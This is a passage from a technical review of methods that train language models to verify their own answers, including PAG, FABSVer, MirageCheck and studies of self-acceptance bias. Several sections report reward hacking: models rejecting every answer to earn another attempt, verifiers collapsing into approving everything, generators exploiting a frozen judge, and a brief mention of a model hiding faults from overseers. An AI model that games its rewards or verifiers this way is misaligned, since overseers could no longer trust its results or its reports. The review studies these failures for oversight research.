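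Jiang and colleagues found clear interference from a different cause. In their method, PAG, the model answers a question and judges its answer, and it writes a second answer only if it rejects the first. When they let the reward for the second answer count towards the verdict, the model learned to reject everything, because a rejection gave it another chance to earn a reward even when the first answer was correct. The true positive rate fell to zero and the true negative rate rose to 100%. Jiang and colleagues prevented this by crediting each verdict only with its own reward.

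Pooling the rewards for answers and verdicts to calculate advantages can cause a milder problem. Suppose a batch contains four answers, one of them correct, and four verdicts, three of them correct. The mean and standard deviation of all eight rewards are both 0.5, so every success has an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. The answers' advantages add up to −2 and the verdicts' to +2. Training then discourages the model's answers overall and encourages its verdicts because verdicts are easier to get right. If the developer averages the rewards for answers and verdicts separately, both totals are zero.

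PAG therefore normalises advantages separately for each role. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with the 1.5B model, this raised final accuracy only when combined with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer, and then only from 64.7% to 65.2%. Pooling averages across the two roles therefore does not seem to have been a major obstacle.

Tango, another method from 2025, avoids conflict over shared weights by training the verifier as a separate model alongside the generator. The developer then has to train and run two models, and the generator benefits from the verifier only through the verifier's rewards.

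### What joint training does to problem-solving

*From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two tasks in the most direct way, as a weighted sum like the classical hybrids. Its method, GRPO-Verif, adds the verification objective to the solving objective with a weight of 0.2. The paper describes the weight as adjustable but reports results only for 0.2, so the experiment can't show which weight works best.

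FABSVer, the single-pass method that Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, took between 51% and 71% as long to train as RISE.

The table compares each method with training on solving alone. Benchmarks and settings differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row. The PAG scores cover only first answers.

| Method | How the model gives its verdict | Model sizes | Solving only | Joint training |
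|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Separate prompt | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 24.0%, 32.5%, 41.7% | 24.4%, 33.5%, 42.9% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Follow-up question | 1.5B, 7B | 52.9%, 43.0% | 56.6%, 43.8% |
| PAG | Follow-up question, then a new attempt after a rejection | 1.5B, 7B, 8B | 61.6%, 34.7%, 32.4% | 62.2%, 36.3%, 35.1% |
| GRPO-Verif | Separate prompt | 3B | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| FABSVer | Same pass as the answer | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 24.0%, 32.5%, 41.7% | 26.6%, 33.9%, 44.1% |
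| Chen and colleagues, alternating | Separate prompt | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 20.2%, 28.5%, 38.9% | 22.7%, 29.4%, 40.3% |

Joint training did not lower the average in any row, which supports the part of Premise 4 about lower performance. The gains range from 0.1 to 3.7 points, and several are small enough to be due to chance. In most of these designs, joint training takes more computation than training on solving alone, because the model has to write verdicts as well as answers.

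FABSVer's gains over solving alone do not come only from verification. Pan and colleagues took the solving-only scores from Liu and colleagues, and their own training differed in other ways. The most important concerns the *reference model*, a fixed copy of the starting model that many methods use to stop training from changing the model too quickly. Pan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r}\big]$$

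where $r$ is the reward and the KL term measures how far the model $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The last term is constant, so once the model stops moving away, the ceiling on its average reward stops rising. FABSVer replaces the reference with the current model every four passes through the data.

Without these replacements, FABSVer and RISE perform about equally well. The verdicts of FABSVer's 3B model are less accurate than those of RISE's (70.8% compared with 74.3%), and its 7B model solves slightly fewer problems (42.6% compared with 42.9%). Much of the improvement in accuracy therefore comes from updating the reference, while writing the verdict in the same pass saves time.

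### Comparing verdicts with a constant answer

Most of these studies measure verification by the share of verdicts that agree with the automatic check. A model that accepts every solution therefore scores its own success rate, and one that rejects every solution scores its failure rate. The table applies this to RISE and FABSVer, which use the same five benchmarks.

| Model and training | Score for accepting everything | Score for rejecting everything | Actual score |
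|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, solving only | 24.0% | 76.0% | 26.8% |
| 1.5B, RISE | 24.4% | 75.6% | 74.5% |
| 1.5B, FABSVer | 26.6% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| 3B, solving only | 32.5% | 67.5% | 35.8% |
| 3B, RISE | 33.5% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
| 3B, FABSVer | 33.9% | 66.1% | 77.0% |
| 7B, solving only | 41.7% | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| 7B, RISE | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| 7B, FABSVer | 44.1% | 55.9% | 73.7% |

The models trained only on solving score a little more than they would by accepting everything, which suggests that they accept nearly all their own answers. RISE's largest improvement, from 26.8% to 74.5% at 1.5B, brings the model roughly to the level of rejecting everything. (RISE uses a separate score for badly formatted answers, so the true figure for blanket rejection may be slightly lower than the table shows.)

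Liu and colleagues cite hard benchmarks such as AIME 2024, where the 1.5B RISE model's verdicts were 85.0% accurate, as a sign that it had learned to recognise its limits. But the model solved only 2.9% of those problems, so rejecting every answer would have scored up to 97.1%. The larger RISE models are better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They beat the better constant verdict (always accept or always reject) by about 8 points at 3B and 12 points at 7B. FABSVer beats that baseline at all three sizes, by 6, 11 and 18 points.

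FABSVer's reward nevertheless favours acceptance. The model earns 1 for accepting a correct answer, 0.5 for rejecting a correct answer, 0.25 for rejecting a wrong answer and 0 for accepting a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $p$ for accepting it and $0.5p + 0.25(1-p)$ for rejecting it. Accepting has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above one third. A model that maximises expected reward would therefore accept answers it considers more likely wrong than right, provided it puts $p$ between one third and one half.

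Pan and colleagues observed that their models at first accepted nearly every answer. As the models solved more problems, their reward for accepting answers rose without any skill at verification. They learned to spot errors only later, when their answers improved more slowly and accepting everything no longer increased that reward.

The same comparison applies to GRPO-Verif's results. Training on solving alone raised the 3B model's verification accuracy from 16.2% to 32.9%, which appears to contradict Chen and colleagues' general claim. It also raised problem-solving accuracy from 28.1% to 38.4%. If the model was judging its own answers, as it does in training, accepting every answer would have scored 38.4%, more than the 32.9% it achieved. The verification gain could therefore come from more correct answers and more usable verdicts, without the model getting better at telling right answers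 from wrong ones.

Joint training raised GRPO-Verif's verification accuracy further, to 37.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 25% to 40%, a difference of six verdicts on 40 problems.

### How many wrong answers the verifiers reject

PAG provides the best evidence that joint training can teach a model to recognise errors, because Jiang and colleagues report both rates. The table covers the models' own answers to MATH500.

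| Model | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before training | 52.9% | 4.4% |
| 1.5B after PAG | 91.2% | 65.8% |
| 7B before training | 57.8% | 14.3% |
| 7B after PAG | 94.2% | 76.4% |

Training the model to revise its answers did not have the same effect. SCoRe, an earlier method in which the model always writes a second answer and never gives a verdict, left the 7B model's true negative rate at 15.2%.

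The 7B model of Zhang, Xu and colleagues judged its own MATH500 answers with 87.2% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for GPT-4o on the same answers. But the model had solved 83.6% of the problems, so accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The paper reports each verifier's accuracy and F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers the verifier accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the 500 answers are the ones behind the 83.6% figure, accuracy and F1 determine how many of the correct answers and how many of the incorrect ones each verifier judged correctly.

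| Verifier | Correct answers accepted, of 418 | Wrong answers rejected, of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained 7B model itself | 414 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 402 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 418 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 411 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 296 | 39 |

The trained model scored well because it accepted nearly every correct answer. It caught only 27% of its own errors, fewer than any other verifier in the table, including a model of similar size with no special training. Llama caught more errors but also rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers, while Claude and DeepSeek-V3 caught more errors and rejected few or no correct answers.

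PAG's 7B model caught 76% of its errors on the same benchmark. The two methods use different starting models, training data, algorithms and rewards, and no experiment has isolated which difference matters. Both have an overall accuracy of around 90%, and a user could not tell from that figure alone whether the verifier catches most errors or misses most of them.

### Judging answers in pairs

Singh and colleagues argue that scoring answers one at a time is part of the problem. A model has no fixed standard for what deserves a 7 out of 10, so it often gives high scores to wrong answers that look plausible. Their method, V1, shows the model two answers to the same question and asks it to rate both from 1 to 10. Each comparison has a weight

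$$w_{ij} = \max\!\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right)$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two ratings and $\tau$ is a small minimum. An answer's final score is its weighted share of wins. If it beats one rival by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 5, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11. Its score is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.11) = 0.86, whereas an unweighted count would give 0.5.

Comparing every pair among 16 answers would take 120 comparisons. V1 can use only 32 by first comparing each answer with a few others and then pairing answers with similar scores, as in a Swiss chess tournament. Across programming and mathematics benchmarks, choosing an answer this way solved up to 10% more problems than scoring each answer separately. These tests used existing models with up to 120 billion parameters and did not depend on joint training.

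Singh and colleagues also trained a single model to generate answers and compare them in pairs. In one programming setting, this improved the model's first attempts by up to 8.7% over ordinary reinforcement learning. When the model could choose among several answers, it gained 7% to 9% over both ordinary reinforcement learning and joint training that scores each answer separately. The programming results matter because the other joint methods in this section were tested almost entirely on mathematics.

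Pairwise judgement is less useful to an overseer who has only one answer to check, because a wrong answer can still win a comparison against another wrong answer.

### Labels for proofs

Joint training on final answers depends on labels from outside the model. Jiang et al. name this as a limitation of PAG, which needs a reference answer for every training problem. Liu et al. and Pan et al. suggest that a trained verifier could replace the reference answers on unlabelled problems, but neither group tried it.

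Proofs often have no reference answer, so for DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to find flaws in written proofs. According to Pan and colleagues, the training used data annotated by people. It also included *meta-verification*, a check on the verifier's assessment, which greatly reduced the number of nonexistent flaws the verifier reported. The generator then learned to write proofs that passed the verifier's checks, and to find and fix problems in its own work before finishing.

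Shao and colleagues alternated between improving the verifier and improving the generator. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to check and so provided new training material for the verifier. They labeled these proofs without more human work by using additional computation for verification. The resulting model did well in competition mathematics, which shows that joint training can work without reference answers.

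DeepSeekMath-V2 still relied on human judgement at the start, and its later automatic labels depend on the quality of the verifier's checks. Repeating the checks can remove occasional errors, but if the verifier consistently misses some kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw will be labelled correct. The outside labels and the second check also guard against a more serious failure, in which a model rewarded only by its own verdicts can learn to approve whatever it writes.

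## Why a model accepts its own errors

Premise 5 requires a verifier to stay accurate on errors its own weights produced. In the most careful test so far, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Training can reduce the problem or, if the model's own verdict is used as its reward, make it much worse.

A wrong acceptance can have three causes:

- *A lenient verifier* accepts most answers, no matter who wrote them.
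- *A convincing error* misleads most verifiers, including strict ones.
- *A shared error* comes from a misunderstanding that affects the generator and the verifier alike, so it misleads mainly the model that made it.

Suppose a model leaves the pen out of the notebook problem and then accepts its own answer of 8 dollars. If the model would also accept 0 dollars, it is lenient. If most other models accept 8 dollars too, the error is convincing. If other models reject 8 dollars, and this model rejects most of their mistakes, a shared error is the likely cause. A likelihood threshold is especially vulnerable to shared errors, because it accepts any mistake to which the model assigns a high enough likelihood.

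### Lenient verifiers

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on very hard mathematics. They collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent competition problems, and paid mathematicians to mark all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification.

The weaker verifiers among the 29 failed by accepting nearly every step. The summary scores imply that GPT-5 accepted about 94% of correct steps and rejected 79% of wrong ones. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only 14% of wrong ones.

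When gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on a scale that combines both rates improved from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 brief checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

Models that read images can be just as lenient. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six open models questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

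### Convincing errors

A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder for verifiers to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers and tested every pairing. As the generator got stronger, one verifier's true negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejected) fell from 0.68 to 0.17, as reported in *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies.

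When judging answers to mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. This compares two generators rather than one generator at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi cite the drop as indirect evidence that a verifier tested before reinforcement learning may do worse once the generator improves.

Zhou and colleagues compared true negative rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. They found that weak generators more often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible mistakes. Strong generators tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, producing a well-organised but wrong solution. The trend held for nearly all the verifiers, so it can't come mainly from shared errors. Shared errors may still have contributed to the fall from 0.68 to 0.17, because Qwen2.5-72B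 and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family.

In the same study, as in *S2R*, verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their result with the given answer. In 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution. A model that checks its own answer this way may repeat its original mistake, get the same result and accept the wrong answer.

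### Isolating the model's own errors

To separate the three causes, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from their six models. They had every model judge every answer with its source hidden, for a total of 122,364 judgments. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a mistake.

They then fitted a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that combines fixed terms with random ones. If $p$ is the probability that verifier $v$ accepts a wrong answer by generator $g$ to a question from dataset $k$, then

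$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_v + b_g + d_k + s_v\,\mathbb{1}[v = g] + u$$

The term $a_v$ measures how lenient the verifier is, $b_g$ how convincing the generator's errors are, and $d_k$ how the datasets differ. The term $s_v$ applies only when the verifier and the generator are the same model, so it measures any extra acceptance of the model's own errors. The random terms, written together as $u$, account for some questions and inputs being accepted more often than others, and for some questions being unusually hard for a particular verifier to judge. Without them, the analysis would treat six judgments of the same answer as independent evidence.

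The result for each verifier is an *odds ratio*, $e^{s_v}$. Odds are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection. If a verifier accepts 30% of other models' errors, the odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. An odds ratio of 2 doubles them to 0.86, so the verifier accepts 0.86/1.86 = 46% of its own errors. The increase in percentage points depends on the starting rate. With the same ratio, a verifier that accepts 90% of other models' errors accepts 95% of its own.

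The last column of the table applies each verifier's odds ratio to the same hypothetical starting point of 30%.

| Verifier | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Own errors accepted, if 30% of others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 | 50% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 | 58% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 | 65% |
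| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 | 70% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 | 79% |

All six ratios are well above 1, so neither general leniency nor convincing errors can fully account for the acceptances. The remaining effect may not come entirely from shared errors, because a model might also favour its own answers for their style, whether or not they are right.

To test this, Jin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. After adjustment for the same differences between models and datasets, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. They also accepted their own correct answers about 10.5 points more often, so a general preference for their own answers could explain more than half of the effect. The remaining 7.1-point average is statistically significant, but individual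 models range from 26 points for Gemma to −7 for Phi. No model's odds ratio for this difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues provides stronger evidence of shared errors. They took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same models solve the questions again from scratch. The models repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, 1,138 times and reached the correct answer only 125 times. The models couldn't see their earlier answers, so a preference for those answers can't explain this result.

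Hard2Verify shows why an experiment has to allow for differences between generators. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, and all three verifiers, including Claude Sonnet 4, were best at catching errors in Claude's. Gemini's difficulty with its own solutions could come from shared errors, but GPT-5 had the same difficulty, so Gemini's errors may simply have been more convincing. The comparison covers only three models and does not separate these causes statistically, so it neither establishes shared errors in frontier mathematics nor rules them out.

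Pandit and colleagues also found that the three models usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. Accepting every step would only have matched the share written correctly, so in those cases the models caught some of their own errors. Self-verification can therefore still be useful, although shared errors make it less accurate.

### Checking one decisive detail

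If solving the problem again tends to reproduce the error, a useful check has to pose a different problem. Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, rechecks accepted answers in three stages. Suppose a model has diagnosed pneumonia from a chest X-ray:

1. *Contrast.* The model answers again without seeing its first answer and this time suggests fluid around the lung. It then writes a neutral question that would distinguish the two diagnoses, such as whether the angle at the base of the lung is sharp or blunted.
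2. *Measure.* In a fresh context, the model answers only that question from the image, with both diagnoses hidden.
3. *Bind.* The model sees the recorded observation and the two diagnoses in random order, and chooses the one that the observation supports. The original acceptance stands only if the model chooses pneumonia.

On average, MirageCheck lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%. Jin and colleagues report that balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, rose from 55.5% to 61.2%. Together, these figures imply that the share of correct answers accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%. The method therefore makes the verifier much stricter but only somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

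A controlled test supports asking about a decisive detail. Five models judged claims about where a marked region lay in an image. With no extra information, they were correct in 48.3% of attempts. Accuracy rose to 57.3% when they were given the relevant coordinate, which was the horizontal position for questions about left and right and the vertical position for questions about up and down. When they were given the other coordinate, which was equally true but irrelevant, accuracy was 44.3%.

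Wrong acceptances do more damage when a model uses its verdicts to revise its answers. Over five rounds of revision with ordinary self-verification, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, accuracy stayed at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the loss but did not make revision useful.

### Learning from reference solutions

Another way to overcome a shared error is to use a correct solution during training. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, observe that a model can often find the flaw in a solution when it is also given a reference solution, because it then has to compare the two instead of solving the problem.

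The method prompts the same model as a teacher, with the problem, an attempted solution and the reference, and as a student, with only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict with feedback, and training moves its token probabilities towards those the teacher would assign to the same text. Training also rewards correct verdicts. The trained verifier works without references.

Wu and Raghunathan tested it by letting a generator revise its answers for up to 20 rounds. Both roles started from Qwen3-8B. They used problems that this model solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, or never solved in 32 attempts. The table gives the share of science problems solved.

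| Verifier | Never solved before | Rarely solved before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Trained with references | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The gains in mathematics were smaller. On the rarely solved problems, the final success rate was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. As the rounds went on, the untrained verifier gave the solutions higher scores even though their accuracy had stopped improving. At the same acceptance rate, answers the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

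Two simpler methods did much worse. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, and fine-tuning on feedback the teacher had already written gave no gain. The second result is consistent with Balcan and colleagues' theory that a verifier should learn from its own decisions, not only from an expert's transcripts.

The trained verifier is a separate copy whose weights no longer match the generator's. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from reference solutions to catch errors typical of its starting weights. It does not test whether one set of weights could learn this and still generate as well as before.

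### Agents that can run tests

Agents that work in a computer's command line can gather evidence by running their own tests. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined ten such agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. For each attempt, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state in a fresh environment, and ran the official test on it to compare the result with the agent's own verdict.

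| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| How often did agents check a complete solution? | 99.5% |
| When a check reported an error, how often was there one? | 92.7% |
| How many wrong solutions did the checks detect? | 61.4% |
| When a check found no error, how often was the solution correct? | 51.5% |
| How many detected errors did agents repair? | 49.4% |

A report of an error was therefore much more trustworthy than a result that reported no error, partly because most first solutions were wrong. The averages are consistent with about 31 correct solutions in every 100. About 28 of those would pass the agent's checks, but so would about 27 of the 69 wrong ones.

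Each agent checked only its own work, so the study can't show how many of the missed errors another agent would have caught. An agent could have chosen a bad test because it was lenient, but if it misread the task and based both the solution and the test on that misreading, the two would share an error.

To improve the checks, Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a solution, then had a stronger one, GLM-5.2, take over, test the solution and repair it if necessary. They kept the successful attempts and trained the smaller model only on the stronger model's part of each. Across three model sizes, the share of tasks solved rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. These gains were 4.5 to 8.6 points larger than those from training on attempts made entirely by the stronger model, which contain few of the smaller model's mistakes.

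### When the verdict becomes the reward

Joint training on outside labels penalises a model for accepting a wrong answer. Where no such labels exist, a developer might use the model's own verdict as the reward. If $\rho_\theta(x, y)$ is the score that the model gives its own answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the average reward can rise in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\rho_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\rho_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \rho_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

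The first term makes answers with high scores more probable. The second raises the scores of the answers the model already gives. In the notebook problem, the average reward increases if the model writes answer A more often, but also if the score for answer B rises from 0.70 to 0.95.

Reinforcement learning usually leaves out the second term by treating each reward as a fixed number. But when the same weights generate and score answers, an update meant to make some answers more probable can still indirectly change how the model scores them.

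Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, observed the result in a 7-billion-parameter model learning to follow instructions. They tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. After 400 steps of training on its own verdicts, the model's score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. They attribute this to *always-yes collapse*, in which the verifier starts approving nearly everything. When every answer gets the same reward, the generator can't learn which answers are better.

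They added three safeguards to prevent the collapse. The model also trains as a verifier, on examples with known labels and on recent answers where a clear majority of its repeated verdicts agree. A penalty discourages "yes" votes on answers that fail the overall check. Each score combines up to eight verdicts. The table compares this approach with other sources of reward.

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
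|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Own verdicts, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Own verdicts, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Separate 20-billion-parameter model | 200 | 82.4% |
| Separate 120-billion-parameter model | 200 | 84.0% |
| Exact program | 200 | 87.2% |

The safeguards turned a loss into a gain of about three points, but the gain depended partly on labels from outside the model. The run with safeguards was only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it does not show that training stays stable over the long term. The frozen copy could not become more lenient, but it gave the generator no useful training signal. Separate and more capable verifiers worked much better.

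### Soft rewards

All the learned verifiers in the table gave *soft rewards*. Another model first breaks the prompt into $K$ requirements, the verifier checks the answer against each one, and the reward is the fraction it marks as met. An answer with two of three requirements marked as met gets 2/3, whereas a single verdict on the whole answer would give it 1 or 0.

Averaging makes the reward less noisy, but partial credit also rewards answers that fail. Dash and colleagues work out when the trade is worthwhile. A wrong answer should earn nothing, so the expected squared error of a single verdict is just the chance of accepting it, $1-q$, where $q$ is the true negative rate. For a checklist, the error combines a bias and a variance, and the checklist is at least as good when

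$$\big(1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta\big)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

Here $q'$ is the true negative rate on single requirements, $\alpha'$ is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one, and $\Delta$ is the share of requirements that the failing answer meets. The formula assumes the verifier's mistakes on different requirements are independent.

Dash and colleagues measured $q = 0.662$, $q' = 0.717$ and $\alpha' = 0.590$ for the 20-billion-parameter verifier. If an answer meets one of three requirements, the left side of the inequality is 0.31, which is below the limit of 0.34, so the checklist helps. If it meets two, the left side is 0.54 and the guarantee no longer holds. Soft rewards are therefore least reliable for answers that are almost right.

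In these measurements, judging requirements one at a time mainly reduced the rejection of correct answers. The true positive rate rose from 0.477 to 0.873, but the true negative rate rose by only about 0.06. A checklist therefore offers little protection against leniency, and a verifier that has learned to approve answers can approve every item.

With separate verifiers and 500 training steps, soft rewards raised the IFEval score to 84.2% and 85.0%, gains of 10.3 and 11.1 points.

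### Freezing the judge

Freezing a verifier's weights prevents it from becoming more lenient during training, but the generator can still learn to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated these two problems in a model that both creates images and judges whether they match a prompt. In one version, the verifier used the weights being trained, while in the other it used the original weights. Both versions trained the generator in the same way, and neither let the reward's gradient change the verifier directly.

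| Measure | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change on GenEval, a test of whether images match prompts | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Judge's accuracy at ranking a fixed set of good and bad images | Stayed at 0.812 | Fell from 0.812 to 0.630 |

Guessing gives a ranking score of 0.5, so sharing weights made the judge considerably worse. But most of the decline on GenEval also occurred with the frozen judge. The images remained clear and varied, but their content drifted from the prompts. In one example, a white truck became a van.

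As the generator changed, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of independent image-scoring models also fell, from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own labels restored some agreement each time, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

Chen and Pan let the judge change for the first 250 steps and then freeze it. Freezing removed 89% of the harm from shared weights, but image quality still declined until they added outside scores for one image in sixteen. The complete method also judges partly noised versions of each image and sends the most suspicious ones for outside scoring. It raised the GenEval score from 49.5% before training to 60.2%. A frozen judge without outside scores lowered it to 44.9%, and an outside judge that scored every image reached 56.0%.

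### How much outside checking a model needs

Gupta and Joshi find a similar pattern across studies of language models. Random verifier errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stop progress or cause a collapse. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a flawed check accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check.

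Rewards based on a model's own majority answer fail in a similar way over long training. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. Outside checking can prevent this. In another study in the survey, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

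A developer can also use a verifier's feedback to guide revisions without making it part of the reward. Wu and Raghunathan tried this with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. They froze their trained verifier and let the generator use its feedback to revise answers, but rewarded the generator only when its final answer matched the reference. After this training, the generator solved 47.7% of the rarely solved mathematics problems on its first attempt, without any feedback, up from 36.7%.

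## What self-critique can tell an overseer

Premise 6 is that an overseer can rely on a model's critiques of its own answers. Critiques help people find faults they would otherwise miss. But a model can correctly judge that an answer is wrong and still misidentify the fault. And even a model that judges mathematics accurately may fail to report something it has a reason to hide.

People want critiques because they can't check every answer in full, and a stated fault is often quicker to check than the whole answer. A programmer who would miss a bug in a thousand lines of code may be able to confirm it within a minute once someone points to the line. *Scalable oversight* is the general problem of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to evaluate directly.

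A mistaken critique also does less harm than a mistaken verdict with no explanation. A programmer who checks the line named in a critique and finds no bug has lost a minute. If the verdict were just "incorrect", the programmer would have to review all the code to discover that the verdict was wrong. This protection covers only the faults that a critique names. When a model finds nothing wrong with its answer, the overseer has no specific claim to check and has to decide how far to trust the verdict.

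### Answering, detecting and explaining

Research on self-critique as an aid to human overseers began largely with a study at OpenAI by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They used joint training, in which one set of weights learned to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, write a critique of it, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise the summary. Paid evaluators wrote the training examples. The study also used four artificial tasks that a program could mark exactly, such as adding six-digit numbers and sorting words alphabetically.

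They distinguished three abilities: producing an answer, detecting that an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw. Suppose a model gives answer B in the notebook problem a low score, but its critique complains only that the solution leaves out the dollar sign. It has detected that the answer is wrong without explaining why. To put the abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues measured the quality $Q$ of the answers that each one yields:

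- *Answering:* take a single answer from the model.
- *Detecting:* take two answers and keep the one the model considers less likely to be flawed.
- *Explaining:* take two answers, have the model critique both, have a person judge how serious each valid criticism is, and keep the answer with the less serious one.

$Q_{\text{detect}} - Q_{\text{answer}}$ measures how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and $Q_{\text{explain}} - Q_{\text{answer}}$ measures how well a person can do so with the model's critiques. If $Q_{\text{detect}}$ is higher than $Q_{\text{explain}}$, the model detects some flaws that its critiques don't convey.

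Detecting flaws and explaining them both beat taking a single answer, except where the model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, detecting also beat explaining, and the gap was about as wide in the largest models as in the smaller ones. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that models can detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

There is a less worrying explanation for part of this gap. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might mark a summary down because it recognises the writing style of an evaluator whose summaries often had flaws, without having found anything wrong with that summary. The gap also varied by task, with detecting ahead of explaining on logic puzzles but behind it on addition and reading comprehension. The comparison favours explaining, because a person confirms each criticism before it counts.

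Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though people found flaws in fewer of those summaries. The artificial tasks showed a similar but less consistent trend. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this trend in general, and did not know whether it would continue with reinforcement learning instead of supervised training.

### Human evaluators with and without critiques

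In the main experiment, evaluators looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight critiques written by the model. The same model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others with a subtle flaw planted in them.

| Summaries | Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model | Evaluator found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| By the model | Average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
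| Misleading, by people | Evaluator found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading, by people | Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading, by people | Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques led evaluators to find more flaws without making them much more likely to raise invalid ones. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but evaluators also found more of the serious ones. The critiques did not save time.

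Only the result for the model's own summaries concerns self-critique, but nobody knew how many flaws those summaries had, so evaluators may have accepted some unfounded criticisms. The researchers knew what the planted flaws were, but people had written them, so they were not the model's own errors. Even with critiques, evaluators missed the planted flaw more often than they found it. The task was also fairly easy, since an evaluator could judge a summary unaided in about ten minutes. On harder tasks, critiques might help more because people have more to gain from them, or less because people would find it harder to tell which criticisms are valid.

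### The value of a verdict
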